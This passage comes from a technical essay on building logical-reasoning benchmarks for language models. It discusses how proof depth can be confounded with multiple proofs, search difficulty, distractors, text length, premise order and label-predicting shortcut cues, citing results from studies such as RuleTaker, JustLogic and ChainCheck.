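*LogicGraph* deliberately creates items with several proofs and lists them all. It counts a set of premises as a proof if the set entails the conclusion and no smaller part of it does. In one example, the conclusion is that Emma can enter a vault. One set of three premises supports it through a PIN, another set of three through a fingerprint, and a set of two through a security escort. No premise belongs to all three sets, so none is necessary. Counting only necessary premises would give this item a score of zero, although its shortest proof uses two premises.

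The generator works in stages:

1. It starts with a conclusion, chooses one of the seven forms of argument, and creates the premises that this form requires. It then treats some of these premises as conclusions and repeats the process until it reaches the chosen depth.
2. It returns to an intermediate conclusion and builds another argument for it. Repeating this step adds more proofs.
3. It gives every new premise a new symbol, unless two proofs are meant to share that premise. This prevents accidental proofs from arising because the same symbol appears in unrelated places.
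4. A language model gives the symbols meanings and writes the story. The theorem prover Prover9 then checks that each step is valid, that the conclusion follows, and that the premises are consistent.

These checks confirm that the listed proofs work, but not that the list is complete. It is complete only if the symbols have distinct meanings. A language model that gave two symbols the same meaning could create an extra proof without failing any check. A designer who needs a complete list could search the finished premises for other minimal sets.

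The benchmark has 900 items, each with 2 to 19 proofs, and an average depth of 6.01. The number of proofs is almost unrelated to the average number of steps (correlation 0.06), so the results can show whether extra proofs make an item easier. Wu and colleagues asked 16 models to find as many proofs as they could. For 14 of them, the chance of finding at least one valid proof was higher on items with eight or more proofs than on items with two to four. For example, it rose from 54% to 66% for o3 and from 57% to 64% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. Asking for many proofs may have increased this effect, because it gave models several attempts at each item.

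Finding one proof was also much easier than finding all of them. Gemini 3 Pro, the best of the models, found at least one proof for 96% of items but only 60% of all proofs.

The simplest solution for a depth test is to keep only items with a single minimal set of premises, as Sileo's deletion test does. Every premise in the proof is then necessary, so proof length equals the number of necessary premises.

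### Separating depth from the rest of the rule base

In both versions of ProofWriter by Tafjord and colleagues, a D5 rule base yields about ten times as many derived facts as a D0 one, so a comparison of D0 with D5 confounds depth with the number of derived facts. Clark and colleagues include questions of every depth about the same rule base within each dataset. Comparing these questions avoids the problem because only the question changes.

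Even then, the types of question have to be balanced across depths. RuleTaker's original depth labels also cover statements that have no proof. The D5 test set has 6,299 questions labelled depth 0 and 2,003 labelled depth 5, but only about 2,000 at each depth have a proof of the statement or its negation. Roughly two-thirds of the depth-0 questions are therefore about unprovable statements, compared with almost none of the depth-5 questions. A curve based on these labels reflects changes in the mix of questions as well as in depth. A curve for contradictions alone avoids this problem.

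A designer can also change the depth by rewriting the rules. The three versions below all start with "Ana is a courier" and test the hypothesis "Ana is exempt".

| Rules | Depth | Proof length | Distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Couriers are licensed. Licensed people are insured. Insured people are not exempt. | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Couriers are licensed. Couriers are insured. Insured people are not exempt. | 2 | 3 | 1 |
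| Couriers are licensed. Couriers are insured. People who are licensed and insured are not exempt. | 2 | 4 | 0 |

All three versions have the same number of sentences and prove the same three facts about Ana, so the richness of the rule base stays fixed. The second version reduces the depth but turns "Couriers are licensed" into a distractor. The third also reduces the depth and keeps every sentence necessary, but uses a rule with two conditions. Something besides depth has to change in both shallower versions. Testing a model on both would show whether its accuracy depends on which of these changes the designer makes.

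### Depth and difficulty

Even a perfectly controlled depth does not measure how hard a problem is in general. A chain of 128 rules is very deep, but a program can solve it by applying one rule after another, and most of the models that Islam and colleagues tested did so almost perfectly. Other problems are hard even though the definition gives them no depth at all. Consider these two rules:

- If Ana is a courier, she is insured.
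- If Ana is not a courier, she is insured.

Suppose Ana is insured if she has a certain property, and also insured if she lacks it. These two rules contradict "Ana is not insured", because she must either have the property or lack it. But forward chaining with explicit negation derives nothing from them, since neither condition is a stated fact, so the reader has to consider both cases. With 20 such uncertain properties there could be over a million combinations, although a good solver can usually rule out many at once.

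Richardson and Sabharwal (2022), in *Pushing the Limits of Rule Reasoning in Transformers through Natural Language Satisfiability*, measured how much of this search RuleTaker requires. They ran the solver Z3 on its problems and counted decisions, where the solver tries a value for an uncertain statement, and conflicts, where it has to backtrack. The median was zero for both. Simple chaining, which takes time proportional to the problem's size, was usually enough.

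To create harder problems, they used 3SAT, a standard problem in computer science. A 3SAT problem is built from variables, which are basic claims that can be true or false. Each statement joins three of these claims with "or", and any claim may be negated. The task is to decide whether all the statements can be true together. The difficulty of random problems depends heavily on the number of statements per variable. With few, there is usually an easy way to make all the statements true, and with many, a conflict is usually easy to find. The hardest problems tend to lie in between, where about half can be satisfied.

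Richardson and Sabharwal took most of their problems from this middle region and translated them into English rules, such as "If carrot and not steak then apples". They also made a hard version of RuleTaker with five to seven variables. To get stated facts and shorter rules, they allowed a claim to repeat within a statement. For example, "The lion is red or red or red" reduces to the fact "The lion is red".

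Two models trained on RuleTaker did far worse on the hard version, where guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Standard RuleTaker | Hard RuleTaker |
|---|---|---|
| T5 | 97.5% | 57.7% |
| RoBERTa | 98.7% | 59.6% |

The drop may have occurred partly because the models had trained on problems that rarely needed reasoning by cases. Training on hard problems helped considerably, and a T5 model trained on the food rules averaged 93.4% on new problems of the same kind with 5 to 12 variables. But its accuracy fell to 51.8% on hard problems with 50 variables, so unfamiliarity with this kind of reasoning cannot be the whole explanation. Both models are old and small by current standards, but the solver's counts do not depend on any model.

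A depth test can separate the difficulty of depth from the difficulty of search. The designer can run a solver on every item, then put the items it solves without decisions or conflicts in one set and those that need a search in another. If accuracy falls with depth in the first set, the cause cannot be that deeper items require more reasoning by cases.

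## Distractors, text length and position

Designers add distractors so that a model has to find the premises it needs. However, the number of distractors and the text length can accidentally change with depth, and either can affect accuracy.

In a simple chain like Ana's, a contradiction at depth *d* needs *d* + 1 premises (one fact and *d* rules). Every other premise is a distractor. A designer who increases the depth must therefore remove distractors or lengthen the text.

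| Depth | Sentences in the proof | Distractors in a 24-sentence text | Total sentences with 18 distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 22 | 20 |
| 3 | 4 | 20 | 22 |
| 5 | 6 | 18 | 24 |

Fixing the text length and fixing the number of distractors can each distort a depth curve. Suppose a model loses one percentage point of accuracy for each step of depth and one for each distractor. If every text has 24 sentences, going from depth 1 to depth 5 adds four steps and removes four distractors, so accuracy stays the same and depth appears to have no effect. Now suppose that depth has no effect but each sentence of any kind lowers accuracy by one point. If every text has 18 distractors, texts at depth 5 are four sentences longer than texts at depth 1, so accuracy falls by four points and depth appears to be the cause.

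Both problems occur in published tests. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) added distractors to arithmetic word problems of limited size, and they acknowledge that longer solutions left less room for distractors. In *CRiT-QA* (Yun, Kwon and Kim, 2026), distractors instead increase with the number of steps. Each question requires a model to link two to four facts, and the text also contains one false chain for every link, each leaving the true chain at a different point. A two-link question can have up to three false links, and a four-link question up to ten. GPT-4o gave exactly correct answers to 43.8% of two-link questions and 31.9% of four-link ones, but either the extra links or the extra distractors could explain the drop.

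### A crossed design

The solution is to combine every depth with every number of distractors. The cells below give the total number of sentences.

| Depth | 8 distractors | 10 distractors | 12 distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 12 | 14 |
| 3 | 12 | 14 | 16 |
| 5 | 14 | 16 | 18 |

If accuracy falls with depth within a column, distractors are not the cause, but length could be. Comparing the three cells with 14 sentences rules out length. The deeper texts among them also have fewer distractors, which should make them easier, so if accuracy still falls with depth, that is strong evidence that depth is the cause. A column with about 100 distractors is worth adding, because differences of two or four may be too small to have a measurable effect.

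This grid still can't separate the effects of depth, distractors and length, because any two of them determine the third. Rewriting the rules removes this dependence. The previous section included versions of Ana's rules with depths of 2 and 3 that both had four-sentence proofs. With 10 distractors each, both texts have 14 sentences. Apart from depth, they differ only in that the shallower version has a rule with two conditions.

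Controlling the share of relevant sentences does not replace a crossed design. *CogniLoad* (Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues, 2025) uses puzzles in which a list of statements changes people's clothes, location and other attributes, and the question is about one person. Statements that change only other people are distractors. The share of relevant statements ranges from 5% to 95%, so a puzzle with 100 statements might have 5 relevant ones and 95 distractors, or the reverse. Most of the 22 models did worst in the middle of this range. GPT-5, for example, scored 97% at the lowest share, 89% in the middle and 91% at the highest. The middle is probably hardest because a model has to keep track of many relevant statements while ignoring many distractors.

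### Kinds of distractor

Distractors vary in how easily a model can dismiss them. These examples could all accompany Ana's premises.

| Kind | Example | What a model needs to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated prose | The harbour froze in January. | The topic is different |
| Rule about separate entities | If Bo is a baker then Bo is punctual. | No name or property appears in the proof |
| Rule that shares words with the proof | Insured pilots are tall. | Nothing makes Ana a pilot |
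| Partial chain | Founders are directors. Directors are not exempt. | Nothing makes Ana a founder |

Partial chains can start from either end of the proof. The one in the table would distract a model that works backwards from "not exempt". A model that works forwards from the facts would be more likely to follow "Couriers are trained" and "Trained people are punctual", which apply to Ana but are irrelevant to whether she is exempt. A designer who wants hard distractors should include both kinds, since a model might work in either direction.

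### Checking that distractors are harmless

A distractor must not create a second proof or make the premises inconsistent. The six prover checks for Ana's item (two for the label and four for the necessary premises) can detect both faults if the designer runs them on the full text, including distractors.

- **Consistency:** The premises must be consistent with "Ana is not exempt". Adding both "Couriers are trained" and "Licensed people are not trained" would fail this check, because Ana would be both trained and not trained.
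- **Contradiction:** The premises must be inconsistent with "Ana is exempt". Distractors can't undo a contradiction in classical logic, so a failure here means that the program has a bug.
- **Necessary premises:** Deleting any of the four original premises must remove the contradiction. If the distractors included the founders' chain and the fact "Ana is a founder", the contradiction would remain, so the designer would reject the item.

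Distractors need a separate check against the twin item, in which Ana is a cook. The distractor "Cooks are insured" doesn't affect the label when Ana is a courier, but in the twin it implies that she is insured and therefore not exempt, which would change the label from neutral to contradiction.

A prover can check only sentences that have a formal version, which rules out most prose. Sileo warns that sentences from essays and books used as padding might interfere with the original problem. Generated distractors can also go wrong if they aren't checked. In the benchmark by Islam and colleagues, the program drew distractor words without comparing them with the words in the main chain. Islam and colleagues report two contradiction items in which a distractor shared a word with the chain, and they did not recalculate the results without them.

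### Accuracy with more distractors

Tian and colleagues tested the effect of distractors on LogicNLI by keeping the relevant sentences fixed and varying the total number of sentences from 10 to 24. They trained and tested separate models at each size, so unfamiliar text lengths cannot explain the results. As the total rose, RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 90.7% to 68.3% and BERT's from 76.3% to 55.9%. Guessing would score 25%. Some of the fall may come from neutral items, which have no proof and therefore no relevant sentences to keep. The shorter texts may have mentioned the hypothesis's words less often, making "neutral" easier to guess.

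In *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024) crossed the number of rules that a proof needed with the number of distracting rules, which shows how the two interact. They counted an answer as correct only if the whole proof was valid. The table gives GPT-4-turbo's accuracy when the necessary rules appeared in the order of the proof.

| Rules needed | No distracting rules | 5 distracting rules | 10 distracting rules |
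|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 99.0% | 98.0% | 97.0% |
| 8 | 99.0% | 89.5% | 81.5% |
| 12 | 96.5% | 80.5% | 57.5% |

Adding ten distracting rules lowered the score by 2 points when the proof needed four rules, but by 39 points when it needed twelve. If distractors only added the same small risk of error to each rule, the loss with twelve rules would be about 6 points. The number of rules measures proof length rather than depth, because a rule could have up to three conditions. Even so, a test without distractors could easily miss a weakness that appears only when long proofs and distractors occur together.

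Yang and colleagues found large drops in accuracy on arithmetic too. On five-step problems, increasing the number of distractors from 1 to 15 reduced the share of fully correct solutions from 43% to 19% for Grok-3-Beta and from 26% to 2% for GPT-4.1. They conclude that distractors do more harm in longer problems. But the formula they fit to Grok-3-Beta's errors at five steps would give an error rate above 100% with 15 distractors, so it is unclear how much problem length adds to the harm.

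The kind of distractor also affects how well models find contradictions. In Logic Haystacks, Sileo varied the text length from 8 to 2,048 sentences and compared generated distractors, which share names and properties with the proof, with sentences from Paul Graham's essays. Models were much worse at naming the contradicting sentences among generated distractors, and their performance was already breaking down at 128 sentences. The same models could find a single planted sentence almost perfectly in texts of at least 32,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), which is longer than the longest text in Logic Haystacks. The sentences they chose wrongly often shared words with the correct ones.

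Scores fell further when the contradiction needed two sentences instead of one. With 1,024 sentences, none of the three models compared scored above 20%. The score measures overlap with the correct answer, so a model that names one of the two sentences and one wrong sentence gets a third of a point. The models were from 2024 and were instructed to answer without an explanation, so the results may not apply to models that reason before they answer.

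Islam and colleagues tested newer open-weight models on a chain of four rules, with up to 128 distracting rules about separate entities. Most models were still reliable with 32 distractors, and many made no errors with 128. The lowest scores were 65% for deepseek-r1:14b with 64 distractors, and 80% for three smaller models with 128. Each score comes from 20 trials, so 80% is compatible with a true accuracy between about 58% and 92%. The test is also easy, because the distractors share no words with the chain.

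Kaiser and colleagues used harder distractors, which have the same form as the relevant statements. When the number of statements rose from 20 to 250, accuracy fell from 100% to 76% for GPT-5 and from 99% to 68% for o3. Longer puzzles had more relevant statements as well as more distractors, so the drop may not be due to distractors alone. A limit of 32,000 tokens on the prompt and response together also affected the results. Gemini 2.5 Pro exceeded it on 268 of its 350 longest puzzles, compared with 32 for GPT-5.

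Distractors can change individual answers even when average accuracy stays the same. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang and Zhai (2026) described a line of people with statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob" and asked about the two people at the ends. Adding distractors about other people barely changed GPT-5-mini's overall accuracy, but 14.8% of its answers changed from correct to wrong and 14.6% from wrong to correct. A designer should therefore compare each item with and without its distractors. Some answers may change by chance, so it also helps to ask the original question twice.

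### Longer texts with the same inference

A text can also become longer without any new rules. In *Same Task, More Tokens*, Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg (2024) built FlenQA, a dataset that includes simplified RuleTaker items with one rule and two facts. They used GPT-4 to expand each fact into a paragraph without adding information, then padded the text from about 250 tokens to 3,000. Mean accuracy across five models and three tasks fell from 92% to 68%. RuleTaker was only one of these tasks, and its items need at most one inference.

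Accuracy fell even when the padding consisted of repeated copies of the two key paragraphs. This padding added nothing irrelevant, so length itself seems to have caused some errors. Most models did better when the key paragraphs were next to each other, and often did best when those paragraphs came last. Models also answered "false" more often as the text grew. On a contradiction test, such a bias could raise accuracy for one label and lower it for another, so the designer should report accuracy separately for each label.

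For most models Levy and colleagues tested, padding from books hurt performance more than padding from other items of the same task. Sileo's results seem to point the other way, since essays were the easier distractors. This may be because Sileo's distractors were more similar to the relevant text than Levy and colleagues' same-task padding was. Levy and colleagues excluded any padding paragraph that mentioned a name or other entity found in the key paragraphs, so a model could use the names to rule out the padding. Sileo's distractors reuse the names and properties in the proof.

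Reasoning models have largely overcome the length effect in FlenQA. *Eureka* (2024) found that every model it tested lost accuracy as the text grew, and that all but one did worst when the key information was scattered at random. According to the *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025), Phi-4-reasoning, Phi-4-reasoning-plus and o3-mini handled longer texts better than the conventional models Phi-4 and GPT-4o, and the location of the key information did not affect them. But FlenQA's 3,000 tokens is now a short text, and a model that can make one inference at that length might still fail to make five.

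### The order of the premises

The order of premises doesn't change what follows from them, but Chen and colleagues found that it could greatly affect a model's performance. When a proof needed twelve rules and there were no distractors, GPT-4-turbo produced a valid proof 96.5% of the time with the rules in proof order, 84.0% with them in reverse, and 80.8% with them shuffled. With four rules, the rate was about 99% in all three orders. Models tended to use the rules in the order they appeared, and when the next rule required a fact that had not yet been derived, they sometimes invented it.

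Where the necessary rules appeared as a group made little difference in these short texts. Chen and colleagues placed all twelve at the beginning, middle or end of a text with ten distracting rules. PaLM 2-L scored 35.0–36.5% across the three positions when the necessary rules were in proof order, and 16.0–19.5% when they were shuffled.

Shuffling every item does not fully separate order from depth. A random shuffle leaves a chain of two rules in proof order half the time, but a chain of five only once in 120. Deeper items will therefore require more searching back and forth, even if the designer shuffles all depths the same way. It is better to test every item in proof order and in several random orders, and to plot a separate depth curve for each.

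Newer results suggest that order still matters, though its effect varies. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) tested models on statements in the order a program generated them and in random order. Shuffling significantly affected accuracy on every type of problem, and improved it on one. The paper suggests that shuffling broke up long runs of related statements that had misled the models.

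Jiang and Zhai found that reshuffling the premises changed the accuracy of GPT models by at most 1.4 points. The premises were already in random order, though, so this doesn't test whether putting them in proof order helps. Changing the wording had a larger effect. Rewriting statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob" as "Bob is behind Amy" lowered accuracy by another 9.1 points for GPT-4.1 and another 11.2 for GPT-5, which used minimal reasoning effort in this test.

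More reasoning reduced these errors. At high reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 scored at least 99% on both the original and the rewritten versions of lines with up to 1,024 people. With 2,048 people, it scored 94% on the original version and 65% on the rewritten one. The task mainly tests how well a model handles long texts, because a question about the two ends doesn't require a long derivation. The person at the front is never behind anyone, so a single statement about that person can be enough to guess the answer.

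### The position of the conflicting sentence

When the conflict is within the premises, the designer also has to decide where to put the sentence that causes it. The table shows how often six of the reasoning models that Islam and colleagues tested gave the expected answer, "Indeterminate", when the denial came before all the other rules and when it came after them. Each item had one distracting rule.

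| Model | Denial first | Denial last |
|---|---|---|
| deepseek-r1-distill-llama-8b | 55% | 90% |
| gemma-4-e2b | 50% | 85% |
| deepseek-r1-distill-qwen-7b | 50% | 75% |
| qwen3.5-9b | 25% | 60% |
| gpt-oss:20b | 75% | 70% |
| gemma-4-12b-qat | 10% | 5% |

Four of these models did much better with the denial last, and the other two showed almost no difference. Two larger models, deepseek-r1:14b and phi4-reasoning:plus, did better with the denial first. Each percentage comes from 20 trials, so only the larger differences are likely to be meaningful.

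A model may also be more likely to treat a denial as a correction when the denial comes last, and could then answer "Indeterminate" without detecting a conflict. The denial should appear first and last equally often at every depth, or an effect of position could look like an effect of depth.

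## Shortcut cues and how to remove them

Shortcut cues are features of an item that let a program predict its label without following any rules. A test can contain them even when its designer has held distractors, length and position constant. One example is the word "not" in ProofWriter's closed-world contradictions. That cue comes from a design choice, so a designer can remove it. Other cues follow from logic itself and are much harder to remove.

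### Two ways of sampling the same problems

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, trained BERT, an early language model, to decide whether a statement can be proved from a very simple set of facts and rules. Every problem is about one person, Alice, and uses 5 to 30 adjectives. The facts are statements such as "Alice is tender", the rules have one to three conditions, and there is no negation. BERT can do this task in principle, because it solved every problem up to depth 10 when Zhang and colleagues set its parameters by hand to carry out forward chaining.

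They then generated training problems in two ways. With "rule-priority" sampling, a program writes random facts and rules and then computes whether the statement follows. With "label-priority" sampling, it first selects at random which adjectives are true of Alice, then writes facts and rules consistent with that selection. Either method can produce any problem of this kind, and the correct way to solve a problem doesn't depend on which method produced it. The table shows the accuracy of the trained models.

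| Training problems | Test problems | Depth 0 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-priority | Rule-priority | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| Rule-priority | Label-priority | 99.8% | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
| Label-priority | Label-priority | 100% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Label-priority | Rule-priority | 97.3% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |

The first and second rows describe the same model at the same depths. The second looks like a typical depth curve, and a researcher who saw it without the first might conclude that the model cannot make six inferences in succession. In the last row, accuracy is lowest at depth 2 and then rises. The shape of a depth curve can therefore depend heavily on how the designer sampled the problems.

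Training on both kinds of problem did not solve this. The resulting model scored 95.6% at depth 6 on new problems from the same mixture, but 55.2% on problems from a slightly altered version of label-priority sampling that tends to give statements more alternative proofs.

### Why the number of rules predicts the label

Without negation as failure, adding a rule can make an unprovable statement provable, but never the reverse. Statements are therefore more likely to be provable when there are more rules.

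Suppose an item's only fact is "Ana is a courier" and its hypothesis is "Ana is not insured". A program picks the item's rules at random from the six that link one of the properties "courier", "licensed" and "insured" to another, such as "Couriers are licensed" or "Insured people are couriers". The item is a contradiction if the rules include either "Couriers are insured" or both "Couriers are licensed" and "Licensed people are insured", because it then follows that Ana is insured. Otherwise, the item is neutral.

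| Number of rules | Possible sets of rules | Sets that give a contradiction | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 15 | 6 | 40% |
| 3 | 20 | 13 | 65% |
| 4 | 15 | 13 | 87% |
| 5 | 6 | 6 | 100% |

If a test has equal numbers of items from each row, a program that answers "contradiction" whenever there are at least three rules will be right 79% of the time. Always answering "contradiction" would score 62%, so counting the rules adds 17 points.

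Any generator that adds rules without regard to the label will make the number of rules a cue to the label. In the rule-priority data, 49.9% of statements were provable when there were 38 rules, and 92.7% when there were 80. Label-priority problems show a similar trend with different percentages, so a model that learns the pattern in one dataset will be misled by the other.

The obvious remedy is to discard items until the labels are balanced at every number of rules, but this can discard most of them. Of the 2,322 problems with 80 rules, only about 170 were unprovable, so a balanced set would keep only 339. In general, if a share *p* of the items has the more common label, balancing keeps a share 2(1 − *p*) of them. To avoid running short of long problems, Zhang and colleagues generated ten times as many as they needed, about 5.6 million, and even then balanced only those with up to 80 rules.

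Balancing the problems helped somewhat. At depth 6, a model trained on the balanced rule-priority problems scored 68.1% on label-priority problems, compared with 57.3% before. The model trained on the unbalanced problems scored 88.3% on the balanced ones, down from 95.5%, which suggests that it had been relying on the number of rules.

Balancing one feature leaves the others in place, and they are stronger cues when combined. Among rule-priority problems with 15 facts, 90.8% of statements were provable. The share rose to 97.5% when the average rule length was also within a narrow range, and to 99.1% when there were also exactly 58 rules. To balance these three groups, a designer would have to generate at least 5.5, 20 and 56 times as many problems as needed, respectively, so balancing every combination this way is impractical.

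### JustLogic's audit of its own items

Researchers usually test current models without training them on the dataset, so the models cannot learn its particular rule counts. Cues can still raise their scores if they match the models' habits. *JustLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark that shows how. Its generator combines seven basic forms of argument and fills them with random everyday sentences, such as "doors are solids". The model must decide whether a hypothesis is true, false or uncertain given the premises. A revised version of the paper, which tests a model released in April 2026, includes an audit of the benchmark's items.

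The audit found two cues in how the generator wrote hypotheses. First, a true or false hypothesis restates the argument's conclusion or its negation, so its wording also appears in the premises, while an uncertain hypothesis is a sentence on the same topic taken from outside the argument. Second, the generator put nearly all true and false hypotheses inside a phrase such as "The claim that … holds true", but only 37.9% of uncertain ones.

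Chen and colleagues measured how well simple methods could exploit these cues.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always answer "uncertain" | 35.0% |
| Word-frequency classifier trained on premises and hypothesis | 38.4% |
| Word-frequency classifier trained on the hypothesis alone | 63.2% |
| Rule based on the phrase around the hypothesis | 66.4% |
| Word-overlap rule, using only the text | 71.8% |
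| Word-overlap rule, using the generator's record of sentences | 79.6% |

The word-overlap rule outputs "uncertain" if the premises don't contain the hypothesis's sentence. Otherwise, it uses negating phrases to choose between "true" and "false". It scored 79.6%, higher than seven of the ten language models in the study.

Two of the results show how an audit can miss a cue. The classifier that read both the premises and the hypothesis did much worse than the one that read only the hypothesis, presumably because the premises added many irrelevant words. Chen and colleagues also gave GPT-4 the hypotheses without the premises, and it scored 33.7%, about the same as guessing. This is good evidence that general knowledge does not help on JustLogic. But GPT-4 had not trained on the benchmark, so it could not learn patterns in the generator's output as the hypothesis-only classifier did. A designer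 needs to train several different classifiers on items from the generator.

Chen and colleagues then rescored the models on items where the shortcut could not help. The table gives some of the results.

| | All items | True and false items only | Items the word-overlap rule gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 88.8% | 85.1% | 83.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.0% | 75.7% | 73.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80.9% | 74.2% | 66.2% |
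| GPT-4o | 65.6% | 51.0% | 55.1% |
| Llama3-70B | 64.6% | 47.6% | 49.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.8% | 29.0% | 43.5% |
| Human participants | 73.0% | 67.9% | 77.8% |

The rule gets almost all uncertain items right, so about nine in ten of its errors are on true and false items. The models found those items harder anyway, so the last column on its own makes every model seem to rely on the shortcut. The middle column is a fairer comparison. GPT-4o, Llama3-70B and GPT-4o-mini did better in the last column than in the middle one, so they probably weren't using the negating phrases as the rule does. Their overall scores were high mainly because they did very well on uncertain items. GPT-4o-mini answered "uncertain" 68% of the time, although only 35% of items had that label.

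Accuracy on false items matters most for contradiction detection. It was 83.2% for GPT-5.5 but 45.1% for GPT-4o, well below GPT-4o's overall score.

Another check in the paper pairs each hypothesis with the premises of a different item. The correct answer is always "uncertain", and GPT-4o-mini gave it every time. But the word-overlap rule would also answer "uncertain" every time, because the new premises don't contain the hypothesis's sentence, so this check cannot distinguish a model that reasons from one that uses the shortcut.

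To remove both cues, the generator should take neutral hypotheses from statements that appear in the premises and use the same phrases equally often for every label. "Ana is married", the neutral example in the first section, has the same flaw as JustLogic's uncertain items, since no premise mentions marriage. The twin item that makes Ana a cook doesn't, because its hypothesis is still "Ana is exempt".

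### Matched pairs

The courier and cook versions of Ana's premises form a matched pair, meaning two nearly identical items with different labels. If both items have the same number of rules, a model cannot use that number to predict their labels. Matching items this way can remove many cues at once, including some that nobody has thought of.

Vompa and Tammet (2026) automated this in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* for the kinds of problem that Zhang and colleagues used. To make an unprovable statement provable, their program adds one rule that completes a proof and removes another rule with the same conclusion. To make a provable statement unprovable in a label-priority problem, it usually replaces one necessary rule with a harmless one. Rule-priority problems often have several proofs, so the program may have to remove a series of rules or facts,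 and it tries to replace each one.

The table shows the correlation between some features and the label, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relationship.

| Feature | Original problems | Altered problems | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of rules (label-priority) | 0.416 | −0.410 | 0.004 |
| Number of rules (rule-priority) | 0.277 | −0.247 | 0.019 |
| Mentions of the statement to prove (rule-priority) | 0.431 | −0.298 | 0.078 |
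| Rules that conclude this statement (rule-priority) | 0.486 | −0.270 | 0.131 |

Each altered problem keeps roughly the same features as its original but has the opposite label, so the correlations reverse. For example, a provable problem with many rules becomes an unprovable problem with many rules. The correlations in the original and altered problems then nearly cancel, although the last row shows that some of the cue can remain.

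The cue may still be useful to a model after the correlations are cancelled. Vompa and Tammet point out that a model might learn to distinguish original problems from altered ones, then treat a large number of rules as a sign of "provable" in the originals and "unprovable" in the altered problems. It could do this only if the alterations left a recognisable trace.

Training on the pairs had mixed effects. Vompa and Tammet trained small models on rule-priority problems and tested them on label-priority ones up to depth 6. The pairs raised the accuracy of the models' direct answers by about 7 points when the models also learned to write out proof steps, but made no clear difference otherwise. Removing a cue evidently does not ensure that a model will learn the inference instead.

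In a test set, a designer can match the items of a pair more exactly by swapping words between two rules. Suppose the premises are:

- Ana is a courier.
- Couriers are licensed.
- Licensed people are insured.
- Trained people are listed.
- Insured people are not exempt.

"Ana is exempt" is a contradiction at depth 3. Swapping "insured" in the third sentence with "listed" in the fourth gives "Licensed people are listed" and "Trained people are insured". It no longer follows that Ana is insured, so the label becomes neutral. Both texts contain the same words the same number of times, so no method based on counting words or rules can tell them apart.

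The swap can break any link in the chain. Swapping "not exempt" with "listed" breaks the last link. Forward chaining then derives three facts about Ana in three rounds, as in the original, but a model that works backwards from "not exempt" only has to notice that nothing makes Ana trained. Swapping "licensed" with "listed" breaks the first link, which such a model would reach only after two steps. However, forward chaining then stops after one round, so the neutral item has much simpler consequences than the original.

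Vompa and Tammet found this kind of imbalance in the original data, where Zhang and colleagues had classified unprovable statements by the depth of the failed backward search, as RuleTaker does. Most of the unprovable problems therefore had few rounds of forward chaining, which gave models another cue. Vompa and Tammet instead classified these problems by the number of rounds before forward chaining stopped. Classifying by either measure can leave the other unbalanced, so a designer should break different links in different pairs and record which link each pair breaks.

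### Edits as cues

Matched pairs fail if a model can recognise the edited item. *ChainCheck* (Han, Kang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with questions that require two passages. For example, one passage might name a film's director, and the other might give that director's birthplace. A program breaks the link between them by replacing the director's name in the second passage with someone else's. The systems under test rate how likely the passages are to contain everything needed to answer the question, and should rate the original passages higher.

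On 2,214 such pairs, a simple program picked the original 99.7% of the time without comparing the two passages. It used a language model to measure how predictable each passage was. The inserted name made the second passage less predictable, which was enough to identify the edited version. The 11 systems tested scored between 73% and 99.8%, so even a nearly perfect score is not evidence that a system followed the chain.

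A simpler audit had missed this cue. On a different dataset, Han and colleagues trained a classifier to identify the broken sets from features such as passage length and word overlap with the question. Chance was 50%. The classifier scored 96% when the program broke the chain by deleting all the relevant passages and 92% when it deleted one, but only 57% when it replaced a name. Replacing a name is clearly better than deleting passages, but this classifier's low score did not show that the edits were undetectable.

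Han and colleagues recommend including an edited item whose label does not change. In their version, the program replaces the name in both passages, so the chain remains intact. On a slightly larger set of pairs, one trained system preferred the original to the broken version 99.5% of the time, but it also preferred the original to the edited, intact version about 93% of the time. Most of its apparent success could therefore have come from detecting edits. Gemma-4-31B-it, which was not specially trained for the task, scored lower overall (86%) but preferred the original to the edited, intact version only about 55% of the time.

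At first, the control's intact version had two edited passages and its broken version had only one. The trained system preferred the intact version about 69% of the time. When both versions had two edited passages, it preferred the intact one about 91% of the time. Designers should match the number of edits before concluding that a model ignores the chain.

Han and colleagues also used a crossed design, in which every edited passage appears equally often in intact and broken chains. This design would give four items for Ana's premises, all of which include "Ana is a courier" and "Insured people are not exempt" and have the hypothesis "Ana is exempt".

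| First rule | Second rule | Extra rule | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Couriers are licensed | Licensed people are insured | Trained people are listed | contradiction |
| Couriers are trained | Trained people are insured | Licensed people are listed | contradiction |
| Couriers are licensed | Trained people are insured | Licensed people are listed | neutral |
| Couriers are trained | Licensed people are insured | Trained people are listed | neutral |

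Each rule appears once in a contradiction and once in a neutral item, so a program that scores each sentence separately and adds the scores cannot beat chance. In the original experiment, all 11 systems beat chance, ranking the intact chain higher in 81–98% of comparisons. But a program that only checked whether a name in one passage matched the title of the other scored 100%. The result therefore shows that the systems detected matching names, but not that they reasoned through the chain.

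The table adds an extra rule to that design to block this shortcut. The rule ensures that each contradiction contains the same words as one of the neutral items. Without it, the linking word would appear twice in the contradictions and only once in the neutral items.

### Testing whether a model uses the proof

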